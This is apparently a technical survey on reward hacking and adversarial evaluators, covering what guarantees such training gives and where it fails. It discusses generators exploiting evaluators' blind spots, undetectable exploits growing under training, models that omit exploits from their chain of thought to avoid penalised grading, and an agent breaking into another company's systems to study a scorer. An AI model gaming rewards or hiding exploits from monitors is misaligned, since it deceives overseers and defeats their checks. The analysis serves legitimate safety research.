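Each evaluator gives the later generators higher scores, which suggests that the generator is improving. The training log doesn't show this because it contains only the diagonal, where each generator is scored by the evaluator with the same number and the reward is always 0.50. If the generator and evaluator were only cycling through the same strategies, the diagonal could look the same, but generator 3 might score lower than generator 2 against evaluator 1. A rising diagonal wouldn't show that the generator had improved either, because the evaluator may have become worse.

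Each column of the table uses one frozen evaluator, so scores from different stages are comparable. Each row tests a generator against past opponents, which can reveal that it has lost an earlier skill. Developers can also test whether the evaluator still detects the exploits of earlier generators. These tests take little compute, but all the evaluators in the table come from one training run and may share blind spots. A generator that exploits a shared blind spot would improve in every column.

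Training therefore also needs an independent measure of quality. When Fanconi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on broad science questions, the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the discriminator scored every token. They could detect this only by checking against the held-out answers. They also used accuracy on one set of problems to choose which version of a model to keep, and reported results on another. This separation matters because choosing the version that scores best on a set of problems mildly optimises for that set.

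For tasks without correct answers, a judge that takes no part in training can serve the same purpose. Damani and colleagues trained their story-writing model with one judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and evaluated it with a stronger one, GPT-5.5, and a different prompt. They also had GPT-5.5 classify 200 stories by tone, pacing and 13 other features. A model trained only to win comparisons did slightly better than VARL when the stronger judge evaluated them, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. A judge that reads one story or one pair at a time can't detect this loss of variety, so developers need to measure it across many outputs.

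Wang used GPT-6.1-Sol to decide when to stop training. After each round, this model estimated how likely held-out pieces of reasoning were to be genuine. The generator's average rose from 0.54 before adversarial training to 0.68 after five rounds, then stopped improving. Real reasoning scored 0.66. When the critic chose the best of four attempts, the generator's average reached 0.82. Generated reasoning can't be more genuine than real reasoning, so scores above 0.66 must partly measure something else, such as how typical the reasoning looks. Developers can use a judge's score for the references as a limit, because gains above it are not evidence of better imitation.

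## What these methods guarantee and what they do not

A generator that still scores well after many rounds against an updated evaluator has passed a harder test than one that satisfied a fixed reward. Developers might conclude that it must be good. The conclusion follows if four premises hold:

1. **Detection.** Some evaluator that the developer can train would penalise every relevant fault at the same time.
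2. **Search.** If the generator has a fault, the search finds an example of it.
3. **Labelling.** The outside check recognises the example as a fault.
4. **Equilibrium.** Training reaches a point where neither the generator nor the evaluator can gain by changing alone.

Suppose the generator still had a fault at equilibrium. The search would find an example, the outside check would label it correctly, and the evaluator could learn to penalise the fault. Either the evaluator could still improve, or it already penalises the fault and the generator could gain by dropping it. Both cases contradict the equilibrium. The theorem behind Self-RedTeam has the same structure, so it guarantees safety only as the judge defines it.

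These guarantees assume that training reaches an equilibrium, and this is the assumption that most obviously fails in practice. Two learners can cycle around an equilibrium without settling, and many convergence proofs cover only their average behaviour over training. The other assumptions can fail even when training has settled.

### Faults outside the evaluator's reach

An evaluator that can detect each fault by itself can still leave some undeserved reward in place. In the earlier game of padding and agreement, the evaluator could penalise either habit but not both, and an undeserved reward of 4/3 remained at equilibrium.

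Some faults don't show up in any single output. Suppose a discriminator can apply 1,000 yes-or-no tests to a short story, such as whether it contains dialogue or ends sadly. A generator memorises m stories, picked at random from the references, and only ever repeats those. For any one test, the pass rate among the memorised stories will be close to the pass rate among all the references. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, limits the probability that the two rates differ by more than 5 percentage points to

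2 × exp(−2m × 0.05²)

Multiplying this by 1,000, the number of tests, gives an upper limit on the probability that any test shows such a difference. With 2,450 memorised stories, that limit is below 1%. If the discriminator has a million tests instead of a thousand, the generator needs only about 3,830 stories to keep the limit below 1%.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a generator with limited variety can produce outputs that a neural-network discriminator of limited size can't reliably tell from real data. The number of distinct outputs the generator needs grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's number of parameters. The generator can therefore keep up with a larger discriminator by memorising more examples, without producing anything new.

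Developers can find this fault with little effort by comparing outputs with each other. If the generator can produce only 2,450 stories, a sample of 60 contains a repeat about half the time. But developers have to think of making this comparison themselves, because the scores from a discriminator that evaluates one story at a time won't reveal the repetition.

### Why a repaired reward can still misrank policies

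An evaluator that detects every fault must still weigh the faults against each other correctly. Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their results with a correction. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

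The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every policy close enough to it. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank the policies identically. A proxy that is only similar to the true reward will therefore always misrank some pair of policies.

An invented example shows why. The proxy below ranks the three kinds of answer correctly but slightly undervalues partly correct ones.

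| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Partly correct | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always gives partly correct answers has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that guesses, with 55% of its answers correct and the rest wrong, has a reward of 0.55 on both. The proxy therefore favours guessing, although partly correct answers have a higher true reward. Maximising the proxy would do no harm if the generator could always be correct, but on problems too hard for that, the generator would learn to guess.

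Suppose the developer finds this pair of policies and raises the proxy for partly correct answers to 0.58. The pair is now in the right order, but a policy that guesses correctly 59% of the time still scores higher than the cautious one on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Further repairs shrink the gap, and only a value of exactly 0.6 closes it. Preferring a guessing policy could lose up to 0.1 in true reward before the repair and only 0.02 after it, so the repair was well worth making. The theorem addresses only whether a misranked pair exists, not how much true reward the mistake loses or whether training would ever encounter it.

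Finite sets of policies are an exception. Suppose the developer will only choose between three policies, one that is always correct, one that is always partly correct and one that is always wrong. A proxy that gives 1 to the first two and 0 to the last never reverses the true order, though it can't tell the first two apart. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful but imperfect proxy of this kind exists for any finite set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line, a condition the original proof used without stating. If they do, any reward that isn't constant along that line either rises or falls along it, so two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders.

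When the set of policies is finite, some unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist, but this exception offers little reassurance to developers who repair a reward repeatedly. Each round corrects the proxy on a finite set of policies, but the next round of training moves to policies outside that set. Strictly speaking, the exception always applies, because a computer can store only finitely many settings of a model's weights, but it provides no way to find an unhackable proxy.

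Guarantees are weaker for agents that train in a learned simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for simulators whose predictions differ from reality, and shows by counterexample that the exception for finite sets does not carry over. It recovers a guarantee by tolerating small misrankings and limiting how far ahead the agent plans.

### What the positive results bound

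Some methods do come with guarantees, but for narrower claims than "the generator is good".

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a reward that a person wrote and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a labeller compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an existing rule of thumb. When the original reward ranks the two behaviours as the labeller does, the training loss discourages any correction. When it doesn't, the loss favours lowering the score of the behaviour the labeller judged worse over raising the score of the other.

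One theorem limits the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds to an amount that grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the limit on the average shortfall per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The theorem assumes that the true reward for an episode is a weighted sum of known features and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires an exploration method that was impractical in the experiments, so it doesn't cover the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested.

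They offer another theorem for that version. If the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that:

- the labeller never makes a mistake, and judges each episode by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones;
- the labeller compares every episode that either policy could produce;
- the repaired reward agrees with every label so far, and the policy is optimal for that reward;
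- the penalties on corrections fade to zero.

The repaired reward is therefore unhackable relative to a set of only two policies, the trained one and the reference. This guarantees that the result is no worse than before, but a reference policy can be poor. The experiments also departed from the assumptions because the simulated labels were noisy and depended on total reward.

The method nevertheless beat the reference policy on all four simulated tasks, which included traffic control and pandemic policy, and matched or beat every rival method within the available number of labels. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept optimising against the finished reward, performance stayed steady in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the insulin-dosing task. A reward that is safe for the policy used to repair it may therefore be unsafe for a policy that trains longer.

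*A simulator that resists exploitation.* Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat simulator training as a minimax game. One player picks the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. To make the game practical, they replace the policy player with a critic that tries to tell real outcomes of an action from simulated ones. For a simulator with discrete states, the largest difference in value for any policy is then at most

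(γ × R_max / (1 − γ)) × κ × ½(ε_model + ε_critic)

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The term ε_model is the error that the critic can still detect, and ε_critic allows for errors that a critic of limited size misses. The factor κ measures coverage as the largest ratio between any policy's discounted visits to a situation and that situation's share of the training data.

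With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of a policy lies between 0 and 10. If both errors are 0.005 and κ is 20, the bound is 0.9, which is informative. If κ is 200, the bound is 9, which is almost uninformative. If some policy can reach a situation missing from the data, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The formula accounts for failures of detection and search through ε_critic and κ. To improve coverage, Dann and colleagues train an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent whose reward is the simulator's error at each step, and collect new data where the agent goes. In five simulated control tasks, this cut the prediction error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On four tasks, policies trained only in the finished simulator came close to the best possible performance in the real environment.

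They also prove that the game converges if both players follow suitable learning rules. This rules out cycling for the average of the simulators, but the latest one may still cycle, so their claim that convergence rules out cycling is too broad.

Dann and colleagues suggest using the same minimax objective for reward models. Reward models are harder to check, because a developer can test a simulator by taking the action in the real world and recording what happens, whereas no measurement reveals the true reward of an essay.

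*A worst case over similar rewards.* Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that doesn't need new labels. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy. Many rewards fit that description, and they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They use an explicit formula to recalculate this worst-case reward as the policy changes.

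With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the policy's true gain over the reference is at least

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

where G is the gain in proxy reward and χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. The table gives this lower bound for a proxy gain of 1.

| Correlation r | χ² = 1.5 | χ² = 2 | χ² = 5 |
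|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.37 | −1.23 |

If the bound is positive, the policy is no worse than the reference policy, which rules out reward hacking in that sense. A policy can move some way from the reference and keep this guarantee if the proxy is good, but hardly at all if the proxy is mediocre. The bound also requires that the policy never does anything the reference policy wouldn't do, because a reward that fits the assumption could be arbitrarily bad for such behaviour. Some of the trained policies broke this rule, so Liu and colleagues left the affected episodes out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how common the unfamiliar behaviour was.

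A developer usually doesn't know r either. Liu and colleagues chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case score, but the true reward may have a different correlation with the proxy. If the real correlation is 0.5 and the developer assumes 0.9, the guarantee in the first row of the table doesn't apply.

### What a clean test says about the search

After the search stops finding faults, developers can test the generator on fresh inputs. Suppose it completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to about 5% at p = 0.1%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

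The bound holds only for inputs that arrive in the same proportions as in the test. Suppose the generator fails half the time on one unusual kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 test inputs. Its failure rate on the test distribution is 0.005%, so it has an 86% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If the same kind of request makes up 10% of inputs after release, the failure rate will be 5%, or 50 times the bound. An attacker who sends only these requests will succeed half the time.

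As in the simulator bound, the guarantee depends on coverage. If no input is more than κ times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment failure rate is at most κ times the test failure rate. With a κ of 3, a test failure rate of 0.1% means a deployment failure rate of at most 0.3%, which is still a useful limit. In the example, κ is 1,000, so the limit is 100%.

The trials must also come from a test that hasn't influenced the generator. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 0.1% of the time, and releases one that gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes by luck. Three thousand failed attacks by a red team show only that this attacker found nothing with this budget. They can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail for users, because an attacker's prompts aren't a random sample of what users will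 send.

### Errors that the evaluator and the outside check share

Random labelling errors do limited damage because later rounds correct them. A check that misses 10% of faults at random will miss the same kind of fault three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. Later rounds don't correct a systematic error, because it recurs in every round.

Suppose 10% of a generator's answers contain an obvious falsehood and another 1% contain a convincing one. The outside check always catches the obvious falsehoods and never the convincing ones. If each round of training cuts the obvious falsehoods to a tenth and leaves the convincing ones unchanged, then after three rounds the measured failure rate has fallen from 10% to 0.01%, while the real rate has fallen from 11% to 1.01%. The real improvement is about elevenfold, but the measured one is a thousandfold. Further rounds will barely change the real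 rate.

When the search finds a convincing falsehood, the check labels it as a good answer, and the evaluator learns to score such answers higher. Giving the search more computing power makes this worse, because it produces more mislabelled examples. Self-rewarding models are the extreme case, since their guarantee is about the model's confidence, not its correctness.

Independent checks help only if their errors differ. Two language models that learned from similar data may both rate the same false claim as true, and a human reviewer who finds the claim plausible will agree. Code execution, measurements and the rules of a game are more useful than another judge because their errors have different causes.

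### When training selects for faults that nobody detects

Training against a detector makes detectable faults rarer, but it can make other faults more common. Suppose a model facing hard problems works honestly 90% of the time, uses a detectable exploit 8% of the time and uses an undetectable one 2% of the time. The undetectable exploit earns 2 points, the detectable one earns 0, and an honest attempt earns 1 on average because it often fails. If each update multiplies every behaviour's probability by exp(reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1, the shares change as follows.

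| Updates | Honest work | Detectable exploit | Undetectable exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 91.5% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 0.3% | 30.8% |

A developer who tracks only detected exploits would think that the problem had almost disappeared. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, but only if undetected exploits earn more reward than honest work. If the two earned the same, the undetectable exploit's share would stay near 2%, so giving the model problems it can solve also reduces the danger.

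More capable models might also hide exploits deliberately. Wang and colleagues cite recent evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can lead models to conceal their intentions, sometimes after later safety training.

The same selection can affect a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers often discover exploits by reading this text. If a grader also reads it and lowers the reward whenever it mentions an exploit, the model can get a higher reward by using the exploit without mentioning it. As of September 2026, OpenAI doesn't show the chain of thought to automated graders. The graders therefore miss some exploits they could have penalized, but the text remains better evidence for human reviewers and monitors. Training on the answers alone may still change the chain of thought indirectly.

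### Whether the evaluator can stay ahead

If any fixed evaluator becomes exploitable once the generator is capable enough, the evaluator has to improve at least as fast. The 2016 proposal for adversarial rewards already required a checker more powerful than the agent. Developers can try to secure that lead by giving the evaluator advantages that the generator lacks, such as:

- training against saved versions of the generator as well as the current one;
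- an archive of every exploit so far;
- more computing time, tools or access to the generator's internals;
- a rehearsal of the generator's next few updates, so that the evaluator can avoid changes that would be easy to exploit.

These measures should help. For example, Zeng and colleagues' weak hacker made graders more resistant to much stronger attackers because it could read the graders' code. But an evaluator's lead over the generator is hard to measure because capability isn't a single scale. KataGo was far better at Go than the adversaries that beat it. Similarly, an evaluator can be better than the generator at mathematics and still give too much credit for a confident tone. Extra training data can also make the evaluator worse if the developer labels every high-scoring answer as bad, a mistake that Bukharin and colleagues' second reward model was meant to prevent.

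*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, objects more generally that many plans for training a main model safely rely on helper models, which its authors expect to be exploitable by default. Their risk ratings are subjective judgements based on how able the main model is to exploit the helper and how much it would gain.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
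|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Assistant to human judges, as in AI debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by letting a model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main model has the strongest incentive to exploit the helper when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards the exploitation. By this reasoning, the discriminators in adversarial imitation belong in the same category as reward models, even though their aim is imitation. Updating the helper with human corrections reduces the risk, but the main model may find new exploits faster than people can correct them. Human judges with AI assistants are harder to fool than human judges alone, but an answer that fools both the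 judge and the assistant is still accepted.

FAR.AI's main evidence is that its authors knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Training the adversary that beat KataGo took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The authors gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They were more hopeful about methods that still work when the helper has weaknesses.

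This record is strong evidence against relying on a perfect evaluator, but training doesn't always need one. A generator learns whichever way of earning reward it finds first and most reliably. If doing the task honestly is easier than finding an exploit, an imperfect evaluator may be good enough for a long time. RARO's discriminator, for example, was useful even though it could be fooled.

An adversarial evaluator makes exploits harder to find, but it doesn't show that none are left. Stronger generators explore more possible exploits, and tasks that run for days in realistic environments offer more of them. Scaling up both sides equally doesn't necessarily preserve the balance, because they learn from different sources. The generator learns from the evaluator's scores, which are limited only by computing time. The evaluator can produce unlimited examples too, but it learns what people want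 only from human labels, measurements and other outside checks, which are much scarcer. One label can settle many similar cases, so the evaluator doesn't need a label for every score the generator gets. But neither model has the information needed to judge a new and ambiguous case, and further play between them won't create it.

Sometimes the developer already knows that a behavior is wrong. Almost any reviewer would say, for instance, that an agent shouldn't break into another company's systems to study a scorer. The developer still has to make sure the reward reflects that judgment, for example by monitoring how the agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Adversarial training is likely to help most with exploits like these, where the correct label is obvious once someone sees the record.

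The table's lower rating for auditing tools suggests keeping some evaluators out of training altogether. Even these lose some independence if developers use their results to decide which training runs to stop or which settings to change. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this to researchers tuning their models to a test set. Developers can slow this loss of independence by consulting a given audit rarely and replacing it once it has influenced many decisions.
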